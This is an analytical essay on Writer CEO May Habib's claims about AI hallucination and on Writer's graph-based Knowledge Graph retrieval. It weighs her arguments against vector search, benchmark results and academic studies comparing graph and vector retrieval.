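# May Habib on AI hallucination and Writer's graph-based retrieval

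## What Habib says about hallucination and how to fix it

May Habib is a Lebanese-Canadian entrepreneur and the chief executive of Writer, a San Francisco company that sells generative AI to large businesses. Her family fled the Lebanese civil war for Canada in 1990, and she often interpreted for them because she was the only one who spoke English, according to Observer's *How Writer CEO May Habib Transforms Language Tech Into Enterprise A.I* (2026). She met her co-founder, Waseem Alshikh, in 2011 after contacting him on Twitter about his work on machine translation. The two ran a translation company, Qordoba, before starting Writer in 2020. Writer's customers include Uber, Accenture and Vanguard. It sells them a family of language models called Palmyra, tools for building applications and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), and a retrieval product, Knowledge Graph, which connects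 the models to a customer's own files.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and nothing in that process checks whether the text is true. A hallucination is a fluent statement by the model that is false or unsupported by its sources. UNC Executive Development's *Closing the Trust Gap in the Era of AI Hallucinations* gives the examples of a chatbot that cites a nonexistent research study and one that credits a famous quotation to the wrong historical figure.

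Grounding means making a model answer from supplied documents, usually with citations, rather than from what it learned in training. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant text and gives that text to the model along with the question. In the standard version, the software cuts every document into short passages called chunks. For each chunk, it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. When a user asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding and picks the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it, which is called vector search.

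Graph-based retrieval chooses text by following recorded links between things, such as the link between a drug and the condition it treats. A knowledge graph stores facts in this form, with the things as nodes and the links as edges, and Writer named its product after the term. Habib argues that businesses need answers tied to their own documents, and that vector search cannot find the right documents once there are many of them.

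### The claims of 2023

Writer launched Knowledge Graph on 11 May 2023. In its announcement, Writer (2023) named two dangers of free chatbots such as ChatGPT, incorrect content and leaks of sensitive data, and said it had "already solved these problems". Habib's comments were mostly about data leaks. She said that customers had no use for "creative stories and sonnets" but needed to protect their "data, brand and reputation", and that Writer let them control what data the model could reach and where that data was stored.

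At launch, Knowledge Graph was partly a fact-checker. According to SiliconANGLE's *Writer introduces new content features for its AI writing platform* (2023), it compared a marketer's draft with the company's internal data, flagged sentences that looked wrong and suggested corrections. It could also answer questions in a chat window, such as how many products the company's online shop carried. The ability to generate new text from its data was planned for later that year. The claim that the problem was "already solved" therefore seems premature, at least for the incorrect content.

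Habib described a more modest use of the model around the same time in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *The keys to unlock the potential of generative AI*, an interview ahead of a London summit that Writer sponsored. She said the product centred on "repurposing and transformation use cases rather than net new knowledge". One customer, a large American healthcare company, had experts who read the news and wrote detailed briefs on research and regulation, which Writer's model turned into newsletters, emails and social media posts. This leaves the model less room to invent, because people have supplied the facts and can check its output against the briefs. Habib's point was that customers already had the knowledge and needed help spreading it, and she did not present this use as a cure for hallucination.

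Keenan (2023), in *Immigrant Entrepreneurs Secure $100M For ChatGPT Rival That Doesn’t Make Things Up*, cited Forbes for Habib's boldest claim, that the latest version of Writer's model would "never create anything factually incorrect". Analytics Vidhya, a data science site, carried the same words along with Habib's reason, which is that the model's architecture puts accuracy ahead of creativity. The encoder reads the question, extracts the relevant data from the customer's database, and then guides the decoder, which writes the answer. "The data is used like an index," Habib said, and a user could see where specific facts came from. In the same article, Reddy, an investor at the venture firm Conviction, supported the weaker claim that encoder-decoder models tend to have much lower hallucination rates than decoder-only models such as GPT-3.

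Both accounts of the remark are secondhand and quote only part of a sentence. The date is slightly uncertain. Keenan wrote on 20 September 2023, when Writer had just raised $100 million, but Analytics Vidhya put the company's total funding at $26 million, the same figure SiliconANGLE had given in May, so Habib probably made the claim before the September round.

Habib was describing a model that answers from a customer's indexed documents, so a charitable reading is that the model would state nothing the documents do not support. Such a model could still say something "factually incorrect", since a company's price list can be out of date and its wiki can be wrong. Keenan also reported that Writer highlights passages that have no source and flags them for review. A company that builds such a flag presumably expects some unsupported text, whether a person or the model wrote it.

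### The case against vector search

Habib gave her fullest argument for graphs in early 2024, on *How Writer CEO May Habib Is Making GenAI Work For the Enterprise*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Madrona. The host asked about a LinkedIn post in which she had criticised vector databases, which store embeddings for vector search. She answered that she did not want to be "the anti-vector DB founder", and called the method "fine" for an assistant that covers about 50 documents, with people querying 100 or 200 pages. But large companies have huge amounts of text that keeps changing and follows no common format, and she said Writer's customers did not think the results on such collections were any good.

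Her example was an assistant for nurses. To answer a question about one patient, the assistant may have to put together:

- a medical history that goes back ten years
- the policies that apply to that patient
- best practice
- government regulation of the treatment
- what the manufacturers say about each drug the patient takes

If software cuts all this into chunks and passes a selection to the model, Habib said, "you just don't get the right answers".

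She did not explain why, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose the nurse asks whether the patient can have a certain painkiller. The relevant passage might be an eight-year-old note about poor kidney function that never mentions painkillers. The note's embedding may then be some distance from the question's, so vector search ranks the note below dozens of chunks about pain relief, and the model answers without it. A graph that links the patient to the kidney condition, and the condition to a warning about the drug, lets the software find the note by following those links.

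A nurse may get a wrong answer because the model accurately reported what was on the wrong pages. Most of what Habib has said in favour of graphs concerns this fault, which is different from making up a research study. Better retrieval can bring the right page to the model, but some further constraint has to keep the model to what is on the page.

Habib said that the graph can come from an ontology (a formal scheme of a field's terms and how they relate), which healthcare and financial companies often already have. Ontologies had a reputation as old-fashioned knowledge management, but in her experience they had become valuable again. For customers without one, Writer had trained a separate language model to work out the relationships.

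Her evidence for these claims was customer experience. She gave no error rates and described no side-by-side trial. The figure of 50 documents is best taken as a rule of thumb, since she called herself "a non-technical person" in the same conversation. She also didn't compare the graph with hybrid search, which adds keyword matching to vector search and takes less work to try than a graph when vector search gives poor results.

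### One obstacle among several

On the podcast, Habib mentioned "the hallucination risks" once, in a list with accuracy, brand and compliance risks. A few months later, at the 2024 VB Transform conference, she ranked the obstacles, which VentureBeat, the event's organiser, reported as low accuracy, inefficiency and poor adoption. She said executives who had been eager to tell their boards about AI eighteen months earlier now dreaded those meetings because they had little to show.

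To support this, she cited a survey of 500 AI executives, of whom only 17% rated their AI applications "good or better". VentureBeat concluded that more than 80% of such projects were not meeting expectations. That somewhat overstates the result, because an executive who rates an application as fair may have expected no more. VentureBeat did not report who ran the survey or what the other 83% were unhappy about. Slow software, high cost or staff not using the tool would all lower a rating. The survey is decent evidence that companies were disappointed in 2024, but it provides very little information about hallucination.

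At the same event, Habib called graph-based RAG "amazing" compared with traditional RAG, but gave her highest praise ("truly fire") to graph-based RAG combined with other components in a composite system. In a demonstration on a hotel company's data, Writer's software split a broad question into narrower ones and showed them to the user. Seeing the narrower questions can help users notice that the software has misread the original before they rely on the answer, whether or not the software uses a graph.

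By the end of 2024, Habib's approach explicitly included human checking, which implies that the model can still make mistakes. In *The future of enterprise AI*, a write-up of a company webinar, Habib (2024) has people design the workflow and inspect its output. In its example, an employee reads a few of the personalised emails an AI system has drafted, to build trust before they go out.

In March 2025, at the HumanX conference in Las Vegas, Habib told This Week in Fintech that Writer's retrieval was "knowledge graph based, not vector based". A year earlier she had been less categorical and still saw some uses for vector search. She also treated accuracy as necessary to make a sale. An insurer that wants to automate claims may need software to process 700 patient files an hour, each about 700 pages long, and may be deciding whether to close a 400-person operation in the Philippines. It will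 not close that operation, she said, if the system does not perform.

In the transcript of that interview, Habib describes a grid with branches of finance along one side and departments along the other. She says the best application is a single cell in it because each use is so specific. The published highlights quote her as saying that the killer product in financial services is "the precision of a cell in a spreadsheet", which sounds like a statement about accuracy, but she was talking about how narrow the uses are.

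Later in 2025, Habib said in Masters of Scale's *How Writer is helping Fortune 500 companies become AI-forward*, "We got to graph based retrieval before anybody else." The webinar write-up had made the more careful claim that Writer was "one of the first" to sell such a system. The May 2023 launch announcement does not settle which claim is right, because it describes indexing and connecting data sources but does not mention nodes, edges or a search that follows links. Being first would earn Writer some credit for foresight, but it would not make its answers more accurate.

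By the time of this interview, grounding had become one control among many. Habib said the task was to build "highly reliable" systems on "highly non-deterministic technology", meaning models that can give different outputs for the same input. Writer combined a language model with retrieval, guardrails (automatic limits on what the system may do or say) and a studio where engineers and business staff build together. Habib compared managing agents to managing employees. An agent's blueprint is its job description, and its prompts and grounding are its training. Escalation paths serve as its managers, and evaluations as its performance reviews. The comparison implies that agents, like new employees, will sometimes be wrong. She had said as much to The Stack, a technology publication, at HumanX, where she looked forward to models that could "learn from every wrong interaction".

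When The Stack asked Habib what had been holding agents back, she said the difficult cases were jobs like claims handling and customer support, where 5% to 15% of cases need a person and take up 80% to 90% of the work. She did not mention hallucination. She said companies have no written procedures for these exceptions. The knowledge is in people's heads, and getting it out is slow and takes a lot of coordination. Her diagnosis is plausible, but it also implies a limit to her own remedy. Retrieval can only supply what somebody has written down, so even a perfect graph of an insurer's documents would lack a senior claims handler's unwritten rules of thumb.

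In 2026 organisations became Habib's main subject. In *How WRITER is building for the era of AI-native enterprise* (2026), a profile by the investor Insight Partners, she dismisses "sprinkling AI as a chatbot" in favour of rebuilding work that runs across many systems. Her talk in Qatar that year appears under Web Summit's title *AI isn't failing, organisations are*. In *The AI leadership reckoning is here*, a February opinion piece for Fortune, Habib (2026) wrote that turnover among top executives was at a record because most companies had spent millions on AI for three years and "haven't actually changed".

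Accuracy remained part of the sales message. Work & Co's *Q&A with the CEO of Enterprise AI Platform WRITER* (2026), from June, introduced the product as one that lets companies use AI without giving up accuracy, brand consistency or control. That description is the interviewer's, and the piece openly celebrates a partnership with Accenture, which has invested in Writer. In August Writer released a new flagship model, Palmyra X6. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) relayed the company's figures of a 52% lower average cost for its agent platform, a 48% gain in speed and a 10% gain in quality, with no separate figure for hallucination.

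Habib has treated hallucination as one risk among several rather than the central obstacle to AI in business. She includes it in a broader concern about accuracy, which topped her list of obstacles in 2024 but has since given way to management and organisational change. She may consider the problem largely dealt with, or customers may no longer ask about it first; her statements fit either explanation.

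### The argument in full

Habib has made her case in pieces, over several years and mostly out loud. Put together in its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. A company in a field such as healthcare or finance can rely on a language model only if the answers are correct and staff can trace them to a source.
2. A model that answers from its training cannot offer this, because the facts that matter are in the company's own documents.
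3. The model must therefore answer from documents that a retrieval system finds for it.
4. In a large and messy collection, the answer often depends on how several documents relate, and vector search over chunks misses those relations.
5. A graph records the relations, so it can bring the model the evidence it needs.
6. A model that has the right evidence will keep to it.

A company with a large document collection should therefore use a graph to ground its models, and it can then trust the answers.

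The first three steps are fairly secure. Few people in a hospital or a bank would dispute the first. The second is close to fact, since a model cannot have learned a patient's file or an unpublished contract from public text. Companies that sell vector search could accept all three.

Habib departs from them at the fourth and fifth steps. These are empirical claims, and a fair test would run both methods on the same documents and questions. She has instead offered the experience of Writer, which sells the graph. L'Orient Today reported that she owns 15 percent of the company and put its value at nearly $2 billion, so she has a financial reason to favour the conclusion. But her work there has also given her a close view of what happens when large companies try these systems on their own files, and the nurse example describes a real difficulty regardless of her stake.

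The argument depends most on its sixth step, which has the least support. The "never" claim requires this step to hold every time. A graph doesn't directly help with it, because choosing the pages and writing the answer are separate operations. If the step holds only most of the time, the argument still gives a company good reason to ground its models, but it can promise only fewer errors, not zero.

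Habib used to add another condition, that the vendor should build its own model. On the Madrona podcast she stressed that Writer's models were built "from scratch", not adapted from open-source ones. In 2025 she asked in The Stack how a vendor could tell a bank like Goldman Sachs about training data when it didn't know what was in the data, as happens with models whose makers publish only the finished weights. That question now applies to Writer's own flagship, Palmyra X6, which Writer made by further training GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The case for graph-based retrieval doesn't depend on the vendor building its own model, since a retrieval system can pass its evidence to any model.

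## How Writer's Knowledge Graph finds and supplies evidence

In *When Vectors Break Down*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Writer's director of developer relations, Sam Julien (2025), described how the company built Knowledge Graph. He asked his audience to treat the account as "a sketch and not a blueprint" of what Writer runs in production. The talk is a better guide to why Writer chose each component than to the current product. Writer's developer documentation is more up to date, but mostly covers what customers can put in, adjust and get back.

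### Two failures in vector search

Writer started with keyword search and moved to vector search because it needed to match text by meaning. Julien reported two problems with the results.

Chunking can separate a fact from the thing it describes. Julien's example was a short history of Apple, which introduced the Lisa computer in 1983 and the Macintosh in 1984. If software cuts the text without regard to its meaning, the Macintosh can end up in the same chunk as the Lisa's launch, and the system then gives 1983 as the Macintosh's year even though the text is accurate. For instance, the cut might fall just after the Macintosh's name and leave "1984" in the next chunk. Vector search then picks the chunk that contains "Macintosh" and a year, and the model reports the only year in that chunk.

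The other problem arises when all the documents use the same words. A phone maker may have thousands of documents about megapixels, cameras and battery life. If an employee asks for a comparison of two phones, passages about dozens of other phones will have embeddings close to the question's. Some passages may not include the name of the phone they describe, because it is on the manual's cover. The model then gets many camera specifications with no way to match each one to its phone.

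Writer has also argued that vector databases are expensive to update, but part of this argument is wrong. In a starter guide, Writer claims that adding new data means recalculating every embedding, because the values depend on the whole dataset. An embedding model usually calculates each chunk's embedding from that chunk's text alone, so adding a document leaves the existing embeddings unchanged. Writer is right that a customer who switches to a different embedding model has to pay to reprocess everything.

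### Turning documents into a graph

A customer starts by uploading files, connecting a service such as Google Drive or SharePoint, or adding web pages, as Writer's *Connect your data to AI with Knowledge Graph* explains. Software splits the text in a way that is meant to keep related statements together. A specialised language model then converts the pieces into nodes and edges. The Apple facts might come out like this (the table is an illustration, not Writer's actual format):

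| Node | Edge | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | made | Lisa |
| Apple | made | Macintosh |
| Lisa | introduced in | 1983 |
| Macintosh | introduced in | 1984 |

Each year is now linked to one machine. Software can find the Macintosh's launch year by following one edge, and what Apple launched in 1984 by following two.

Writer built the specialised model because converting text into a graph was becoming difficult and costly at scale. It runs on ordinary processors or small graphics chips. Julien thought a team starting today could adapt an existing small model instead. He gave no error rate for the conversion, which matters because mistakes stay in the graph. If the model attaches 1983 to the Macintosh, every later search that relies on that edge will return the wrong year.

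Writer's descriptions also differ on what the nodes are. In the documentation, they are entities and concepts, as in the table. But Deanna Dong, a product marketing lead at Writer, told VentureBeat that Writer breaks data into small pieces and links them, so that "a snippet about security is linked to this tidbit about the architecture". Links between snippets can bring related text to the model, but they don't record which year belongs to which computer.

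Writer first kept its graph in a graph database, which is designed to store nodes and edges and follow the links quickly. As the database grew, costs rose and the team reached the limits of its expertise. Cypher, a query language for graph databases, did not work well for the similarity matching Writer needed. Language models also did better with text queries than with complex graph structures. Writer therefore converted the graph to JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and put it in a search engine based on Lucene, an open-source library for searching text. Julien said this handled large amounts of data without slowing down, though he gave no measurements. He added that he was not condemning graph databases and that a team might not run into these problems now.

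### Finding the passages

According to the documentation, Knowledge Graph answers a question by traversing the graph to find relevant information. Yet the controls in Writer's *Configure Knowledge Graph query parameters* are those of a hybrid search system:

1. If the customer turns on sub-questions, a model splits a complex question into as many as ten narrower ones, with a default limit of six.
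2. The software discards text that scores too low on keyword match or on similarity of meaning. Text must pass both thresholds, which are 0.7 by default on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It ranks the remaining text by a mix of the two measures, weighted equally by default.
4. It passes the best snippets to the model. The default maximum is 30, although Writer recommends between 5 and 25.

None of these settings controls how many links the software follows or how much a link counts in the ranking. Systems normally measure similarity of meaning with embeddings, which are vectors, so Habib probably overstates the difference when she calls the product graph-based and "not vector based".

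The two thresholds could also exclude relevant text in the cases where a graph should help most. The old kidney note in the nurse example, which never mentions painkillers, would probably fail both. It could still reach the model if one of the sub-questions is about the patient's kidneys, or if linked text bypasses the filter, but Writer's guide to the settings does not explain whether it does.

### Reading many passages together

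Writer built its own version of Fusion-in-Decoder to combine the evidence it finds. The design comes from *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020). Like the model Habib described in 2023, it has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes each passage separately, along with the question. The decoder then uses all the encoded passages together to write the answer.

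Separate encoding saves a lot of computation. In each layer, the encoder compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other token in the same input. Joining *n* passages of *T* tokens each into one input requires *n*²*T*² comparisons, while encoding them separately requires only *nT*². Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens. If every passage is 250 tokens long, the joined input requires 625 million comparisons per layer and the separate passages require 6.25 million. Doubling the number of passages quadruples the encoder's comparisons if they are joined but only doubles them if they are separate. The whole system does not become 100 times faster, because the decoder still has to use every passage.

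The saving makes it practical to give the model more passages. Izacard and Grave found that going from 10 passages to 100 raised performance by 6% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and by 3.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. With 100 passages, the right page can rank 60th in a search of a company's repetitive documents and still reach the model.

The drawback is that the encoder cannot use one passage to interpret another. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *KG-FiD*, addressed this by adding a knowledge graph. They used passages from Wikipedia and links from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph whose entries match Wikipedia's articles. For each question:

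- Vector search fetches 1,000 passages.
- The software links two passages if Wikidata directly connects the subjects of their articles.
- A graph neural network, which adjusts each passage's representation using those of its neighbours, scores the passages again. The best 100 go to the encoder.
- A second network of this kind scores those 100 using the encoder's output, and the decoder gets the best 20.

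Reranking means scoring passages again after the initial search. With reranking, the larger version of the model answered 53.4% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary Fusion-in-Decoder. On TriviaQA, it scored 69.8%, compared with 68.7%. When the second reranking took place early in the encoder, the model roughly matched ordinary Fusion-in-Decoder using 38% of the computation.

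These results do not measure Writer's system. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, which lines up neatly with Wikipedia, whereas a model builds Writer's graph from a company's mixed files. The experiment also does not show how much the links contributed, because Yu and colleagues tested the system without each round of reranking but did not test the same reranking without the links. And in KG-FiD the graph only reorders passages that vector search has already found, so it could move the kidney note up from 800th place but could not retrieve a note that vector search had left out of the first 1,000.

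Julien said that Writer's own version "really helped our hallucination rate", but gave no figure. It is unclear whether the current product still uses Fusion-in-Decoder, which needs a model with a separate encoder. Decoder-only models lack one, and none of the settings in Writer's documentation refer to the technique.

### Showing sources and flagging claims

Knowledge Graph returns its answer with a list of sources, each containing a file's identifier and the snippet that the model used. If the customer has turned on sub-questions, each one comes with its own answer and sources, according to Writer's *Ask questions to Knowledge Graphs*. This output records what the software searched for and found, but not how the model got from the snippets to its answer, although Julien described it as exposing "the thought process".

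Customers can also turn on citations within the text of an answer. In Writer's *Work with inline citations in Knowledge Graph responses*, each citation leads to a snippet and, for files, a page number. The sample answer there opens by listing three product categories without a citation, and cites the product catalogue only for the next sentence, about industrial tools. Readers therefore still have to notice which claims are uncited and check that the snippets support the rest.

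A setting controls how closely the model keeps to its sources. The default, 0, is meant to keep it close to them. Writer illustrates the highest value, 1, with an answer about a product that supports JSON, in which the model adds that "other formats might be possible". Such an addition may be harmless in brainstorming, but a bank or hospital would want to avoid it.

Writer has also offered claim detection, which checks finished text. The company said in *Our new, data-to-desktop, enterprise features* (2023) that the feature already highlighted statements that needed fact-checking and would work with Knowledge Graph. This is presumably the flag for unsourced text that Keenan reported later that year. A user clicks a shield-shaped button, and the software highlights claims that Writer cannot verify.

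Writer's help page *Claim detection* defines a claim as a statistic, a quotation or an anecdote. A false statement that a product works with a particular phone is none of these, so it might go unmarked. Writer also warns there that its model "has no way to confirm that the statement is factual" and tells customers to have a human editor check facts before publication. This warning is much more cautious than Habib's "never" claim of 2023.

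### The case against a graph database

Jo Kristian Bergum, who has worked on search for 25 years, thinks most companies building retrieval systems do not need a graph database. Husain and Bergum (2025), in *You Don’t Need a Graph DB (Probably)*, argue that engineers keep looking for one tool that will solve retrieval. Engineers first settled on vector databases, then turned to graph databases after Microsoft researchers published a technique called GraphRAG. In that technique, a language model extracts the entities and relationships from a whole collection of documents, and software later follows those relationships to answer questions.

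Bergum's main argument is that this technique does not require a particular kind of database. A knowledge graph is a list of triplets like the rows in the Apple table, and it can be stored in a spreadsheet file or an ordinary database such as Postgres. Facebook ran its early social graph on MySQL, another ordinary database. The hard part is keeping the triplets accurate as documents change, which requires either repeated, costly processing by a language model or experts' time. A graph database does not remove that work, and it gives the company another system to run.

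Some companies may not need retrieval. Bergum described one that was struggling with a complex RAG system for just 300 documents, and he advised it to put them all into the model's input. For larger collections, he and Husain recommend collecting real questions, labeling which documents are relevant to each, and then measuring whether a graph finds more of those documents than a simpler method does. They accept that a graph database makes sense for a company that must follow links very quickly, has a graph too large for simpler storage, or asks questions that require many steps, such as finding friends of friends of friends.

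Their point that vector search already uses graphs is weaker support. A common algorithm, HNSW, does find nearby embeddings by moving along links between them, but those links connect texts with similar embeddings. They do not record that Apple introduced the Macintosh in 1984, which is the kind of information Writer wants from a graph.

Writer replaced its graph database with a search engine, which supports Bergum's view of databases. Julien told his audience that they could get the benefits of a knowledge graph from a graph database, Postgres or a search engine. He opened the talk by citing Bergum's account of the rise and fall of vector databases.

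Both sides agree that plain vector search is not enough for large and repetitive collections. Husain and Clavié (2025), in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, argue that compressing a whole document into a single embedding loses critical information. But the improvements they favour mostly don't use a graph of facts. One is late interaction, which keeps detailed information about each token instead of reducing a passage to one embedding. Another is keeping several indexes of the same material, each suited to a different kind of question.

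The disagreement is therefore about whether a company needs to extract explicit links or could do as well with good hybrid search and reranking. Writer's starter guide calls graph-based RAG "the only scalable solution for generative AI in business contexts". Julien's two examples don't establish that, because both problems have simpler remedies. Larger or overlapping chunks would often keep the Macintosh and its date in the same chunk. The phone maker could label every chunk with the name of the phone and search only the chunks for the two models in question.

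The nurse's question is a better argument for links, since the kidney note resembles it in neither wording nor meaning. Even there, a system could first look up the patient's conditions, find the kidney problem, and then search for painkillers that are unsafe with it. Whether this would work as reliably as a graph would have to be tested, and neither Julien nor Bergum offered a direct comparison. A graph should be judged against a well-built hybrid system, the kind that came second to Writer's product in the company's own test, *Comparative Analysis of Retrieval Systems in the Real World* (Mozolevskyi and AlShikh, 2024).

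## Whether the graph makes answers more accurate

Writer's main evidence that its graph improves accuracy is a test it ran in 2024. Two of its employees, Mozolevskyi and AlShikh, compared Knowledge Graph with seven other retrieval systems on RobustQA, a question-answering benchmark by Amazon researchers covering eight subjects. Most of the rivals combined a search product with another company's language model. Some used the vector databases Pinecone and Weaviate, or LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are toolkits for connecting a search system to a model.

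| System | RobustQA score | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Writer Knowledge Graph | 86.31 | under 0.6 s |
| LlamaIndex with Weaviate (hybrid search) | 75.89 | under 1.0 s |
| Azure Cognitive Search with GPT-4 | 72.36 | over 1.0 s |
| LangChain with Pinecone and Cohere | 69.02 | under 0.6 s |
| LangChain with Pinecone and OpenAI | 61.42 | under 0.8 s |
| Canopy (Pinecone) | 59.61 | over 1.0 s |
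| Google Vertex AI Search with Bison | 51.08 | over 0.8 s |
| Amazon SageMaker | 32.74 | under 2.0 s |

If the score is the percentage of correct answers, Writer's product got about 137 of every 1,000 questions wrong and the runner-up got 241 wrong. That would be 43% fewer errors, which customers would notice.

The ranking is out of date, since GPT-4 and Bison are several generations old. But in mid-2026, Writer's developer documentation still cited the report as support for the claim that graph relationships can improve accuracy, and its starter guide still advertised the score of "over 86".

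### Whether the graph earned the score

Even if the ranking is right, the graph may not be the reason for it. Mozolevskyi and AlShikh describe Writer's entry as a graph search algorithm combined with a language model and "retrieval awareness", but they do not define that term or name the model. They also did not test the system without the graph, which would have been the most direct way to measure the graph's contribution.

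The rivals' scores suggest that components other than the graph matter a lot. Two of the systems used LangChain with Pinecone, one with OpenAI's technology and the other with Cohere's. Neither had a graph, but the Cohere version scored 7.6 points higher. Writer beat the runner-up by 10.4 points, so a better language model or better embeddings could account for much of its lead.

Writer's *RAG benchmarking* (2024), the blog post that announced the results, called all seven rivals vector-based. The test was slightly broader than that description suggested, because the runner-up used hybrid search. But the runner-up was only one hybrid system, and Writer did not report how carefully anyone had tuned it.

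Outsiders cannot check the result because the report gives no scoring formula, code or separate scores for the eight domains. The conference's written notes on Julien's talk similarly criticize the scoring and timing details as insufficient for a fully reproducible comparison. The notes also correct the claim that Writer's system was the fastest, since the LangChain system with Cohere has the same limit of 0.6 seconds. In the report, Mozolevskyi and AlShikh call Google's score the lowest, although Amazon's was 18 points lower. This error does not change the ranking, but it suggests that nobody checked the text closely against the table.

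### What RobustQA measures

Han, Qi and colleagues (2023) built RobustQA to test whether systems trained on Wikipedia questions still work in fields such as finance, biomedicine and technology. Mozolevskyi and AlShikh present it as a test of how well systems handle different phrasings of a question, but the RobustQA paper does not describe any test of paraphrased questions. Writer may have run the benchmark correctly and described it wrongly, or it may have rewritten the questions, in which case its score is not comparable with other RobustQA results.

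Han and colleagues used two measures. HIT@5 is the share of questions for which a correct answer appears somewhere in the top five passages, so it tests only the search. F1 tests the final answer by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. If *p* is the share of the system's words that match the reference and *r* is the share of the reference's words that the system included, then

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

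Suppose the reference answer is "frequent flyer status" and the system writes "your frequent flyer status matters most". Three of the answer's six words match the reference, so *p* is 0.5. The answer includes the whole reference, so *r* is 1 and F1 is about 0.67, even though the answer is right.

The best system that Han and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 37.31, and the best search method had an average HIT@5 of 62.79. Writer's 86.31 is far above both. Language models had improved by 2024, but they tend to answer in full sentences, which lowers F1. Writer therefore probably used a more lenient measure. The ranking could still be fair if Writer scored all eight systems the same way.

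The averaging method also matters, because one domain, web search, accounts for 31,760 of the 47,932 questions. Han and colleagues gave each domain equal weight, and their best system averaged 37.31. It scored 78.51 on web search and between 21 and 46 on each of the other domains, so weighting by the number of questions would have raised its average to about 62.4. Mozolevskyi and AlShikh do not say which average they used.

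If the score is weighted by number of questions, it depends mostly on trivia. The web-search questions are clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, such as "magic-making mickey mouse movie of 1940". A language model may be able to answer *Fantasia* without searching any documents, so retrieval may not have contributed to a correct answer.

A more basic problem is that RobustQA hardly tests what Habib says graphs are for. In the six domains that Han and colleagues annotated themselves, annotators marked each answer as a short stretch of text within one passage and were told not to join separate excerpts into one answer. A system could therefore do very well on RobustQA and still fail to answer the question from Habib's nurse, which draws on several documents.

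Another company, webAI (2025), has since reported a higher RobustQA score, more than 94%, for its own product, which also uses a knowledge graph. But this is a HIT@5 score, which counts a success whenever the answer appears in the top five documents, whether or not a model then answers correctly. webAI also searched whole documents instead of the 100-word passages that Han and colleagues used, so each result had more text in which the answer could appear. In a related post, webAI claimed a lead of more than 7 points over the previous best. That matches the gap between its score and Writer's 86.31, so webAI was probably comparing its success at finding documents with Writer's success at answering questions.

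### Which questions a graph helps with

Academic researchers have since run fairer comparisons of graph and vector retrieval. In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven graph methods on medical guidelines and pre-20th-century novels. They chose old novels partly to reduce the chance that a model would know the answers from training.

*WildGraphBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used documents that are closer to a company's messy files. The researchers collected the web pages that Wikipedia articles cite, including news stories, blogs and public reports, and left in the menus and other clutter. A language model then wrote 1,197 questions from the Wikipedia statements that those pages support. Every retrieval method used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to write its answers, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of Writer's test.

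The table gives the vector search score and the highest score by any graph method for each kind of question. The vector search on the novels and guidelines includes reranking.

| Documents | Kind of question | Vector search | Best graph method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | Single fact | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| Medical guidelines | Single fact | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| Web pages | Single fact | 66.9 | 71.5 |
| Novels | Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 |
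| Medical guidelines | Complex reasoning | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Web pages | Several facts | 35.1 | 47.6 |
| Novels | Summary | 51.3 | 64.4 |
| Medical guidelines | Summary | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| Web pages | Summary | 15.8 | 14.6 |

Scores can be compared only within a row. Xiang and colleagues' measure combines factual agreement with similarity of meaning, so 60.9 does not mean that 60.9% of answers were correct. Wang and colleagues report the percentage of answers that a second model judged correct. For summaries, they instead use a version of F1 that compares facts rather than words.

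A graph rarely improves answers to questions that need a single fact, such as which region of France contains Mont-Saint-Michel. On the novels, all seven graph methods scored below vector search with reranking. On the web pages, only HippoRAG2 beat vector search, and the other graph methods scored between 36% and 61%. One passage is usually enough to answer such a question, and following links from it can bring in related text that does not help.

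Graphs do better when the answer depends on several pieces of evidence. On the novels, the best graph method led by more than 10 points on complex reasoning. Wang and colleagues' questions about the web pages included 191 that no single source was enough to answer. Microsoft's GraphRAG answered 91 of these correctly, and vector search answered 67. This supports Habib's claim that vector search misses relations between documents.

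The gain was smaller on the medical guidelines, at about 3 points for complex reasoning. The guidelines are the closest of the three collections to Habib's nurse example, although they are much tidier than ten years of patient notes.

The table also overstates how well graphs do, because it shows only the best of several graph methods, picked after the results were in. A company has to choose one in advance, and the choice matters. Microsoft's GraphRAG had the highest score for summaries of the novels, but for summaries of the medical guidelines it scored 41.9, compared with 65.8 for vector search. HippoRAG2 was more consistent. It finds the nodes that match the question and spreads a score outward along their links, so passages with several connections to the question rank highest. But it correctly answered only 75 of Wang and colleagues' questions that required several facts, eight more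 than vector search, a difference that could be chance.

A system can find more of the evidence and still give worse answers. On the complex questions about novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved 88% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64% for vector search with reranking, but its answers scored 38.5, compared with 42.9. The text it retrieved was also much less relevant on average, which may have made it harder for the model to pick out the useful parts. HippoRAG2 retrieved less of the evidence, 70%, but its text was far more relevant and its answers scored 53.4. Following too many links in a graph can therefore bring in enough irrelevant text to cancel the benefit of finding more evidence.

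Following links can also use many more tokens. Xiang and colleagues found that plain vector search used an average of 879 tokens per question on the novels and HippoRAG2 used 1,008. Microsoft's GraphRAG used about 39,000, even in the mode that searches around particular entities instead of summarising the whole collection.

Neither study's main comparison includes hybrid search. Wang and colleagues tested keyword search and vector search, but only separately. The results therefore show that a good graph can beat plain vector search on harder questions, but they don't answer Bergum's question of whether something simpler would do as well.

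### More answers, but about as reliable

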